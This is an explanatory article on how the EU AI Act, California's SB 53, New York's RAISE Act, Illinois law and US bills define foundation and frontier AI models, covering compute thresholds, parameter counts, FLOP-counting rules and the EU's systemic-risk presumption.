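# Defining foundation models and frontier models in law: compute thresholds, user numbers and output rules

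## What a legal definition of an AI model has to do

A legal definition of a "foundation model" or a "frontier model" determines which AI models, and which companies, a statute, regulation or executive order applies to. The European Union, South Korea, China, California, New York and Illinois have all adopted rules that cover the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and each had to define the models covered. This is difficult because no physical boundary separates a frontier model from an ordinary one, yet a company needs to know whether the law covers it, ideally before it spends money on developing a model. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Institute for Law and AI, 2024) warns that if the term is vague, some companies will pay to comply with duties they do not have and others will break duties they did not know about, leaving the public less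 protected and increasing litigation.

### The trained file and the product around it

An AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a plan for calculating with them. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Training sets these parameters. Software repeatedly gives the model text with a word missing, compares the model's prediction with the real word, and adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. Fine-tuning is further training of an already capable model on a smaller and more specific set of examples, such as good customer-service replies. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely.

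Inference means running the finished model to answer a question, without changing its parameters. Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. It gives developers much of the larger model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost, as the Center for Data Innovation points out in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). A developer that releases "open weights" posts the parameter file for anyone to download, run and retrain, sometimes under a licence that restricts its use.

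A model's training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train it. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Policy papers regularly confuse this total with a speed, the number of operations per second.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as the trained parameters and the architecture (the plan for calculating with them), and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface. By these definitions, ChatGPT is a system rather than a model, because it combines a model with a chat window, standing instructions, filters and search tools. Regulators focused on products for years before they turned to models. The paper's review of laws, standards and academic papers found 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms,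 but only 43 of an AI model.

The difference between a model and the product built on it affects who is legally responsible for what. In a Chinese case over the chatbot app AlienChat, a court convicted the app's developers of producing obscene material. It did not blame the underlying model, because it found that components the developers had added led the model to produce the material. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the personal data OpenAI had used to train the model, but let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures to the product. Sun and colleagues note that the disputed data may have been in the model's parameters, which a website notice does not change.

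Several companies can be behind the same chatbot, and lawmakers have to decide which ones a law covers. The developer is the company that trained the model. A deployer runs the model, or a product built on it, without having trained it. A downstream modifier takes someone else's model and trains it further.

### Where the words come from

The term "foundation model" dates from August 2021, when more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University published a report on the subject. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of later tasks. The group rejected "language model" as too narrow, since the same methods worked on images and protein sequences, and "pretrained model" because it described the technique but not the change in how people build AI.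 They also rejected "general-purpose model" because it doesn't convey that these models are unfinished and serve as a base for other people's work. EU legislators nevertheless chose "general-purpose AI model". The Stanford group also observed that every product built on a model inherits that model's flaws, which is a decent argument for putting some duties on the model's developer instead of regulating each product separately.

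"Frontier AI" got its regulatory meaning in July 2023 from *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Anderljung and colleagues used the term for highly capable foundation models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. They chose "could" over "do" because many of the safety practices they proposed come before anyone knows what a model can do. To find candidates, they suggested starting with models trained with some very large amount of compute and refining the scope from there. They also admitted that their definition was too imprecise for use in regulation.

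Legislators kept the term "frontier model" and the compute threshold used as a starting filter, but several US laws now use the threshold as the definition: a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This differs from ordinary usage. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, called the most capable foundation models "frontier models" and gave eight examples from March 2025. Only one of them, xAI's Grok 3, is on the list of models above 10^26 operations that the think tank CSIS published in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), using estimates from the research group Epoch AI.

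### Five parts, in one short statute

For a legal definition of an AI model to work, the law has to specify five things: the kind of model, the trigger that brings a particular model or company under the law, who is bound, what they must do, and how the trigger can be changed later. All five are easy to find in California's SB 53 of September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the full text.

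Under the act, an AI model is a foundation model if its training data are broad, its developer designed it to be general in what it produces, and people can adapt it to many different tasks. A chess engine meets none of these criteria, however much computing went into it.

A model is covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations. The developer must count the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so splitting the work into stages does not keep a model below the threshold.

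The law binds a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or begun training such a model and has used, or intends to use, more compute than the threshold. Because intended compute counts, the law can apply to a company in the middle of a training run. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

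Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and must send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

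The weak part of California's law is how it updates its threshold, because only a new statute can change it. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions and recommend updates to the legislature. It must consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would cover it, and whether outsiders could check this.

It helps to run a few imaginary companies through this:

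- A start-up with $80 million in revenue trains a chatbot model on 2 × 10^26 operations. It owes the transparency report and the incident reports, and no framework.
- The same start-up takes in $600 million. The following year it owes a framework too, though the model has not changed at all.
- A bank puts the start-up's model behind its customer-service page. It owes nothing under the act, because it trained nothing.
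- A rich lab trains a model on 9 × 10^25 operations. It also owes nothing, even if its model is better than the start-up's.

### Speed limits and engine sizes

That last result looks perverse, and it comes from what the trigger measures. California's legislature is worried about catastrophic risk, which the act defines, in short, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Nobody can determine that risk by inspecting a model file, so the legislature based the trigger on a proxy, which is something countable that stands in for the risk.

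Speed limits, for example, are meant to stop dangerous driving, which is hard to measure, so they set a number that a camera can check, such as 30 miles an hour. Lawyers call a rule like this over-inclusive because it catches harmless cases, such as a careful driver doing 34 on an empty road at dawn. It is also under-inclusive because it misses dangerous ones, such as a driver doing 28 in thick fog while reading a text message. Legislators deal with this partly by keeping a vague offence of careless driving alongside the speed limit.

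Training compute is a less direct measure of danger than a vehicle's speed. It is a proxy for a model's capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and the Institute for Law and AI warns that a proxy for a proxy is especially likely to drift away from its purpose. A compute threshold is more like a motorcycle licence based on engine size. Bigger engines usually make bikes faster, and faster bikes are usually more dangerous, but engineers keep getting more speed out of small engines, and a licence limit gives them another reason to do so.

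Laws that must apply during development tend to rely on training compute, a crude and indirect measure, mostly because of timing. A developer can estimate training compute before starting, and a regulator can verify the figure with reasonable confidence. Nobody can generally measure a model's capabilities until training is over, and the standard tests for them are hard to design well. Risk is even harder to measure.

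The Institute also borrows an alternative to the ladder from chemicals law. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a chemical is "new" if it is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list, and new chemicals face stricter control. Similarly, a frontier model would be one that regulators do not yet understand, and models would leave the class as they became familiar. Someone would still have to decide which models count as familiar, which would again require either a proxy or a regulator's judgement.

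A definition that covers too many models harms different people from one that covers too few. Over-inclusion makes developers of harmless models pay for audits and reports, which the Center for Data Innovation calls a "compliance tax". Under-inclusion leaves a risky model outside the one regime built for it. In the findings of SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may be needed then. The California report called thresholds "imperfect but necessary tools", which seems fair, provided someone can correct them when they turn out to be wrong.

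### Statute or regulation

Who can correct a threshold depends on whether it is in a statute or a regulation. Legislatures enact statutory definitions, while regulatory definitions come from agencies or, occasionally, executive orders. The Institute for Law and AI explains that agencies have more expertise and can change a rule without a new law, but that a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court. An agency can clarify a statute's definition but generally cannot override it. Congress often puts a broad description in the statute and leaves the detailed one to a regulation. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 followed the same pattern. It described dangerous models broadly, directed the Commerce Department to set technical conditions, and used 10^26 operations as a placeholder until the department did so.

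US agencies can change rules faster than Congress can change laws, but they are still slow. An agency normally has to publish a proposed change, take public comments, answer them and then wait at least another 30 days, a process that can take from several months to several years. White House review of important rules typically adds months. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines kept overtaking the figure, so the Clinton administration kept raising it, and eventually the measure became useless.

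Courts have also made definitions written by agencies less secure. The Energy Department once ruled that motors of up to three horsepower were "small electric motors" under a federal statute. Manufacturers sued, and in 2011 a court upheld the rule under *Chevron* deference, a doctrine that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright* in 2024, and the same rule would probably be harder to defend now. Congress can avoid the problem by stating outright that an agency may define "frontier model". But an agency with permission to update a compute figure may have no power to switch to a different measure if compute stops being useful. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

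### The main texts as of December 2026

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). It was the first US state law aimed directly at frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of that state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois enacted its own law on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on the same day as New York's, but many of its duties begin only in 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

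Congress is further behind. LegiScan's entry for the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the bill was introduced and referred to committees on 23 July 2026. A rival bill, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, also from the U.S. House of Representatives, went to committee in March. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 AI bills approved by committees over the summer had reached the House floor.

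The EU figure in the table works differently from the American ones. Crossing it creates a rebuttable presumption that a model poses "systemic risk", which stands unless the developer proves otherwise. The European Commission can also designate individual models below the figure as posing systemic risk.

| Jurisdiction and text | Date | Status | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | 2024 | In force; duties for general-purpose AI models since August 2025 | 10^25 operations (presumption) or designation, for the heavier duties |
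| US: Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | No longer in force; President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| US: executive order on early government access to models | June 2026 | In force | None that binds; companies take part voluntarily |
| US: FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | July 2026 | Bill | 10^26 operations; heavier duties by revenue and AI spending |
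| US: AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) | March 2026 | Bill | Any one of: high-risk capability, 10 million monthly users, 10 million monthly downloads, 10^26 operations |
| California: SB 1047 | 2024 | Never law; the governor vetoed it | 10^26 operations and $100 million training cost |
| California: SB 53 | September 2025 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue |
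| California: AI Transparency Act (SB 942) | 2024 | Law; legislature moved the start from January to August 2026 | More than 1 million monthly users of a generative AI system |
| New York: RAISE Act | December 2025, final text March 2026 | Law; starts January 2027 | As SB 53 |
| Illinois: SB 315 | July 2026 | Law; starts January 2027 | As SB 53 |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | January 2025 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 operations, under a decree, for safety duties |
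| China: Interim Measures for Generative AI Services | July 2023 | In force since August 2023 | Offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China |

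## Describing the kind of model: broad data, generality and size

Most of these laws describe the kind of model they cover before they give any number. In the American laws the description rarely changes which models are covered, because a company that uses 10^26 operations on a model is almost always trying to build a general one. The description matters much more in the EU, where any company that puts a "general-purpose AI model" on the market has to write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, even if the model is far from the frontier. Open-source developers can skip some of the paperwork. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines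 on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

### How the EU arrived at its definition

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, had no category for foundation models. It sorted AI systems by "intended purpose", meaning the use a company had in mind for its product. Software for choosing between job applicants, for example, was high-risk. A model with no particular purpose had no obvious place. If a company built a high-risk product on someone else's model, the proposal left the two companies to settle by contract how they would cooperate.

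In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, France proposed a definition of general-purpose AI systems while holding the presidency of the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate. The definition listed functions such as image and speech recognition, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The Council kept this approach in its official position that December. It defined a "general purpose AI system" as one that its provider intended to perform "generally applicable functions", including translation, pattern detection and question-answering, and that might be used in many contexts. A speech recogniser could therefore count as general because it was useful in many products, even though it performed only one task. The position gave companies at the start of the supply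 chain duties of their own, but a provider that excluded all high-risk uses in good faith was exempt from the extra requirements.

In its June 2023 position, the European Parliament moved the duties from the system to the model, so that they applied before anyone had built a product. It also adopted Stanford's term "foundation model", which it defined as a model trained on "broad data at scale", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many distinctive tasks. This definition excluded speech recognisers.

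The Council and Parliament then had to agree on one text. In a set of expert commentaries on AI definitions, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues recount that the Council preferred self-regulation, out of concern for young European firms, while Parliament wanted public disclosures from every foundation model. On 28 November 2023, the Council's presidency offered a compromise in a note, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023). It replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", an approach the presidency called technology-neutral, and kept "general-purpose AI system" for versatile products built on a model. The bigger change was that the definition no longer mentioned design or adaptability and instead required the model to be able to do a wide range of tasks competently. Negotiators reached a political deal on 9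 December.

The final text, Article 3(63) of the AI Act, added a requirement of "significant generality". Its parts work like this:

- *"trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale"*. Self-supervision means training such as missing-word prediction, where the data supply their own answers and nobody has to label anything. The word "including" comes before this phrase, which makes it an illustration. A model trained some other way can still qualify.
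- *"displays significant generality"* and *"capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks"*. These are the core of the definition, and both concern what the model can do.
- *"regardless of the way the model is placed on the market"*. A download, a paid online service and a model buried inside an app all count.
- *"can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications"*. This is what remains of the Council's worry about supply chains.
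- An exception for models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. It is narrower than it looks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as on the market if a company uses it only internally, but for a process essential to a service it sells.

Legislators deliberately emphasized what a model does. They explained in the Act's preamble that the definition should rest on a model's "key functional characteristics" (*Recital 97*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

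### The American formula

The EU did not adopt Parliament's wording, but several US laws and bills use a similar definition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the three-part definition in California's SB 53: broad training data, a model "designed for generality of output", and adaptability to many "distinctive" tasks. This is nearly the Parliament text of June 2023, including the slightly odd word "distinctive", but it omits "at scale". New York's law, as quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, has the same three parts, as does the FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives.

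A model has to meet all three clauses. The data clause covers what the model was trained on, the design clause covers what the developer intended, and the adaptability clause covers what other people could adapt the model to do. None of them requires the model to perform well, which the EU definition does require.

A language model trained only to predict text rambles when someone asks it a question, but a little fine-tuning would make it a usable assistant. It is a foundation model in Illinois, while in the EU its developer could at least argue that it doesn't yet perform anything competently. The definitions also differ for a model that a company trains purely to write software, but that customers discover can draft decent contracts and plan holidays. The EU definition covers it because of how it performs. The American definition uses the word "designed", so the company's lawyers could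 argue, though it would be a stretch, that nobody designed the model for generality.

Such disputes rarely matter in the US while the compute threshold determines which models are covered. But one part of both the Illinois act and the FRONTIER bill uses the description without a threshold. Information from a model doesn't count towards "catastrophic risk" if the public can already get something substantially similar from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore point to a library book that contains similar information, but not to a rival's chatbot that provides it, however small that chatbot is. Whether a small specialist model counts as a foundation model could then determine whether a developer has a reportable risk.

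The FRONTIER bill would let the Commerce Department raise thresholds but not change the three-part description, so if "broad data set" stopped making sense, Congress or the courts would have to deal with it.

### Words that leave room for argument

None of these texts defines "broad". Text scraped from across the internet surely qualifies, but it is unclear whether the complete archives of every medical journal would, even though they cover surgery, statistics, ethics and hospital management in dozens of languages.

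Whether a model can perform a "wide range" of tasks depends on how finely someone divides them up, and neither formula lists the tasks or sets a minimum number. Translating between a hundred languages could count as one task or several thousand, and playing three hundred different video games could count as one task or three hundred.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, pointed out that "significant generality" remained undefined even after the Commission issued guidance on it. Stan Adams of the Wikimedia Foundation, writing in the collection by Lenhart and colleagues, complains that "competently" is undefined too. Adams also questions whether only competent models need regulating, since incompetence is often the reason for rules among humans. The definition assumes that a company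 knows the range of tasks its model can perform at launch, but a company that would prefer not to be covered by the law has a motive not to test very hard.

President Biden's 2023 executive order covered models that "generally" use self-supervision. The word could mean that most of a model's training is self-supervised, or that models of this kind usually use some self-supervision. The difference between these readings was small when nearly all training was text prediction, but it grows as reinforcement learning makes up a larger share.

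*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* contrasts definitions that depend on subjective judgements about a model with objective criteria that a lab can look up. A lab can plan around an objective figure, but the figure goes out of date, while vague wording such as "a wide range of tasks" will still be meaningful in 2040.

### Parameter counts

The most obvious objective measure is the size of the model. Biden's order required "at least tens of billions of parameters". Under the much lower figure in recital 98 of the EU's AI Act, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision at scale, "should be considered to display significant generality". The recital helps courts interpret the Act but is not binding.

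Anyone with the model file can easily check its parameter count. Parameter count and training data size both tend to rise with capability. The Institute for Law and AI nevertheless prefers training compute, because it tracks performance more closely and is hard to manipulate, but the institute sees some value in keeping the other measures as a partly redundant backup.

Definitions based on size go out of date quickly as models grow. In 2019 Google's BERT seemed a very large language model, with 340 million parameters and a training set of about 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Four years later, large models had tens or hundreds of billions of parameters and were trained on more than a trillion tokens. A threshold set just above BERT's size would soon have covered almost all new language models.

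Developers also learned to get more out of small models by training them on far more text. One example in the Commission's guidelines is a language model with only 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens. It was trained on roughly ten thousand times as much data as BERT but is less than twice its size, so a rule based only on size would treat the two models as similar.

### The Commission's 10^23 test

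In guidelines published on 18 July 2025, the Commission set two criteria that companies can use to check whether a model meets the definition in Article 3(63). A model's training must have taken more than 10^23 operations, and the model must be able to generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Meeting both criteria indicates that a model is a general-purpose AI model. The Commission chose these simpler criteria because it decided that listing the capabilities and tasks that make a model general wasn't feasible.

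The Commission chose compute because it is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so one figure covers both. The figure of 10^23 is roughly what developers use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a lot of data, which is the kind of model recital 98 describes. The Commission gives language special treatment because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it considers that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. Image and video generators qualify on the weaker ground that flexible visual output suits many different tasks.

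The Commission's April 2025 draft was stricter. It proposed a threshold of 10^22 operations and a rebuttable presumption that models above it were general-purpose (Orrick, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models*, 2025). The Commission then noticed that several of its reference models below 10^23 came from academic groups and non-profits that had trained them only for research. It decided that these models did not represent what the Act should cover, so it dropped them and raised the threshold tenfold. It also replaced the presumption with an "indicative criterion". Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the end of July, still gives 10^23 as the threshold.

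The criterion can be wrong in both directions, and the guidelines allow for that. A model that meets it but "exceptionally" lacks generality is out of scope, and a model that fails it but "exceptionally" has generality is in scope. The word "exceptionally" seems optimistic, because the guidelines give one example of a model in scope and nine of models out of scope, and in six of those nine the Commission finds the criterion met but excludes the model as too narrow. These six include a text-to-speech model, a music generator and a model that sharpens low-resolution pictures. The last shouldn't have met the criterion, since it works from an image and the criterion specifies text-to-image. All six examples assume 10^24 operations, and it is unclear whether anyone would use that many to sharpen pictures.

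The number gives companies a starting point, but hard cases still depend on the undefined words. The developer of an ordinary chatbot can now settle the question quickly, which is an improvement. The Commission can also change its approach without new legislation, and it has said it may take benchmarks (standard tests of ability) into account in future. Adams suspects that revised guidance will always trail slightly behind the technology, which seems likely. The guidelines tell companies how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

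### Four models under both formulas

The chess and speech examples below and their compute figures come from the Commission's guidelines. The other two examples use figures from the guidelines' annex, which describes real models without naming them. The American column is an interpretation of the statutory text, because no regulator has published worked examples.

| Model | Meets the EU's 10^23 criterion? | EU general-purpose AI model? | US foundation model? |
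|---|---|---|---|
| Chess model, 10^24 operations | No, it produces neither language nor pictures | No | No |
| Speech transcriber, 10^24 operations | Yes, it writes text | No, if transcribing is all it does well | Probably not |
| Image generator, 1 billion parameters, about 10^23 operations | Borderline | Probably | Arguable |
| Small language model, 3.8 billion parameters, 7.5 × 10^22 operations | No | Arguable | Yes |

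None of them is a *frontier* model in the US, because even 10^24 operations is a hundredth of the American threshold.

A compute threshold alone would eventually cover a chess engine trained with enough compute, even though such an engine threatens nobody. A description that requires generality would easily exclude it, so a description is useful alongside the threshold.

The transcriber's training data may well be broad, since it could include thousands of hours of people talking about everything from football to tax. Other developers could adapt the model for captions, dictation or call-centre records. It falls outside the American definition mainly because its maker designed it to do one job. In the EU it passes the numerical test but is excluded because its range of tasks is too narrow. It would have been covered by the Council's 2022 definition, which listed speech recognition. If the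 developer adds translation, then summaries, then answers to spoken questions, the product becomes general at some point, but no text defines that point.

The image generator's training compute is almost exactly at the EU threshold. The Commission estimates that training took 200,000 hours on one type of chip and rounds the resulting compute to 10^23, which is the threshold. The unrounded figure is slightly higher, at about 1.08 × 10^23. But the guidelines accept estimates that are off by as much as 30%, so the developer could honestly report a figure on either side. The EU answer on generality is clearer, since recital 99 gives large generative models, including those that make images, as typical examples of general-purpose models. The American wording is harder to apply. Because every output is a picture, one could argue that the model has a single task, drawing what the caption describes.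 One could also count logos, textbook diagrams, film storyboards and fake news photographs as separate tasks.

The small language model is the hardest to classify. It is plainly a foundation model under the Illinois definition, because it is trained on broad text and produces adaptable text. The Commission's criterion suggests that it is not general-purpose, because its training compute is below 10^23. But under recital 98 it should count as general, because it has nearly four times the recital's one billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The recital's answer seems better here, since Microsoft's Phi-3, a model of the same size, outscored much bigger models on a common test of knowledge.

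The 600-million-parameter model is too small for the recital's rule of thumb, but its very large training set takes it to 1.3 × 10^23 operations, over the Commission's line. The preamble and the guidelines therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which of the two models the EU regulates, and neither is binding.

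## Training-compute thresholds: how the operations are counted and what follows

The Commission's figure of 1.3 × 10^23 operations for the 600-million-parameter model is the product of 6 × 600 million parameters × 36 trillion tokens. Developers can use the same formula, or one based on chips and hours, to work out whether a much larger model passes 10^25 operations in the EU or 10^26 in the US. Deciding which work to count is harder than doing the multiplication, and the EU and American texts sometimes differ on this.

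### Two ways to estimate the total

The formula for language models is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per parameter.

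The European Commission offers this shortcut only for some "dense" language models, meaning models that use all their parameters on every token. Many large models now use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. For these, P should be the number of parameters used per token, because the full count could overstate the compute several times over.

The other formula starts from the hardware:

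C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the top speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that top speed the chips achieved. U is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples. A developer with decent logs can measure utilisation, but an outsider has to guess. Guessing 50% when the true figure is 35% inflates the compute estimate by more than 40%.

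Using a chip's top speed can also cause errors, because that speed depends on numerical precision. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and roughly twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers, so using the wrong figure from the specification sheet puts the estimate out by a factor of about two. The Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision.

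Developers may use any method that keeps within the guidelines' 30% margin of error, but they must write down their assumptions. They must report the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, although the second digit isn't very reliable with a margin that wide.

### A model that crosses both lines

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

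6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

A training run of about 3.6 × 10^25 operations is 3.6 times the EU threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American one. At 50% utilisation, 16,000 H100s perform about 7.9 × 10^18 operations per second, so the run takes 53 days and passes the EU threshold during the fifteenth day.

The developer then uses another 7 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning to make the model better at mathematics and programming. This raises the total to 1.06 × 10^26, just over the American threshold. The model still has the same number of parameters, so nobody could tell from its size that it had passed the threshold.

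The result depends on what counts as reinforcement learning. The model first generates attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training on those attempts takes another six. If the developer trains on all of them, generating the attempts uses a quarter of the 7 × 10^25 operations and updating the parameters uses the rest. Counting only the operations that update parameters gives a total of 8.85 × 10^25 for the whole model, which is under the American threshold. Generation takes an even larger share when developers discard most of the attempts.

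The American texts count computing "for" reinforcement learning. The natural reading includes the model's attempts, since reinforcement learning requires them, but this isn't explicit in any of the texts. The total is also only 6% over the threshold, and estimates of training compute are often off by more than that.

### What the EU includes

The European Commission counts compute differently for its two thresholds. For the 10^23 test of whether a model is general-purpose, it counts only compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts the broader *cumulative* compute. *Recital 111*, in the preamble to the AI Act, lists pre-training (the first and usually largest training run), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what this includes. The guidelines turn this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that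 contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model produces for use in training. A developer must count the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't public, including any data it discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. The compute used to generate publicly accessible data doesn't count, because that data may be impossible to tell apart from other data on the internet. A developer could presumably reduce its total by publishing its synthetic data, but its competitors would then have the data too.

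When existing models are combined, their training operations are added together. Two models trained on 6 × 10^24 operations each are below the EU threshold, but a model made by merging their parameters has a total of 1.2 × 10^25 before any further training.

Some spending stays out of the total:

- Safety tests and other evaluations, because they measure the model without improving it.
- Exploratory research and failed experiments, where the only benefit is what the staff learned.
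- Training a separate model to score attempts during reinforcement learning.
- Training the larger "teacher" model in distillation.

Under the last exemption, none of the operations used to train the teacher count towards the small model, even if there were 2 × 10^26 of them. If the teacher generates private training data for the small model, the developer has to count the operations used to generate it, but these are usually far fewer than the teacher's training took.

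The guidelines don't cover large training runs that crash. Under the general rule, work that the developer loses and repeats should count only once, because only the repeat contributes to the model. If the developer restarts from a saved version, all the work up to that version should count.

Splitting training into stages doesn't help a developer in the EU stay under the threshold either. The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main pre-training run to the end of its life, including any later training by the same developer. A chatbot model that is trained further every few months therefore keeps adding to its total, even if the company gives each version a new name. This is open to some legal argument, because Recital 111 refers to work that improves the model "prior to deployment", whereas the Commission tells developers in its guidelines to keep monitoring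 the total throughout the model's life.

### High-impact capabilities and the presumption

In the EU, heavier duties apply to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Training a model with more than 10^25 operations is evidence that it belongs in this class, but does not define the class. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as of 27 July 2026), a model belongs if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

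Article 3(64) of the Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to such capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through products built on a model. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from harm to things like public health, security and fundamental rights.

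This standard is relative, so it rises whenever a lab produces a better model. The Commission confirms in its guidelines that the standard is not a fixed level of capability.

The compute threshold is fixed. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the July 2026 amendments to the Act did not change that figure. The definition of high-impact capabilities, however, depends on the best models, so the threshold matches it less closely as those models improve. A model slightly over 10^25 can be well behind the best models, in which case the presumption is wrong and the developer has to say so.

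The threshold can also miss a highly capable model. An efficient developer might match the best models with 8 × 10^24 operations. Under the wording of Article 51, its model would then have high-impact capabilities, and under the guidelines the duties would apply from that moment. But the guidelines tie the duty to notify the Commission to the compute threshold and, for companies that modify someone else's model, to a separate compute test. The efficient developer therefore couldn't tell from its operation count that the duties applied. In practice, the Commission would probably have to identify the model and designate it.

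Developers of models in the class must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The Act's paperwork exemptions for open-source models do not apply to this class.

### Notifying the Commission and arguing back

A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve thousands of chips long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before they begin. If the estimate is over 10^25 operations, the two weeks start then. If it is lower, the developer has to track the compute it actually uses in case the plan changes. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model in the example would have to notify the Commission before the first day of training.

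Along with the notification, the developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing, under the European Commission's *Article 52*, that because of its specific characteristics the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The guidelines describe two arguments the developer could make.

One argument a company can make against the presumption is that its model isn't among the most advanced. It should send actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to include details such as the architecture, the amount of training data and the tools the model will use. The evidence must be strong enough to "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model is over the threshold, so a developer whose model used 1.2 × 10^25 operations has a much easier case than one whose model used 9 × 10^25.

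The company could instead accept that the model is among the most advanced but argue that it poses no systemic risk. This argument seems almost certain to fail. The Commission won't accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason, because in its view a model with safeguards still poses risks that someone must keep managing. It is hard to think of a highly capable general model for which the argument would succeed on other grounds.

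A company that notifies before training will find even the better argument hard to make, because it has no finished model to test and must predict from smaller models that the new one will be mediocre. Few companies will want to put that prediction in writing while they are raising money to build the model.

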